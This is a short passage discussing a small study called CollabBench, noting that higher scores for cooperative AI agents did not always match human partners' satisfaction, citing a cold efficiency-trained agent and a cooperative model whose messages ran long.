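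Higher scores don't necessarily mean happier partners. Participants in the small *CollabBench* study felt that the agent trained only for efficiency was cold. Liao and colleagues' cooperative model scored well, but the length of its messages might have been a problem, since people didn't always read them to the end. Asking one question after each game could have shown whether they minded.
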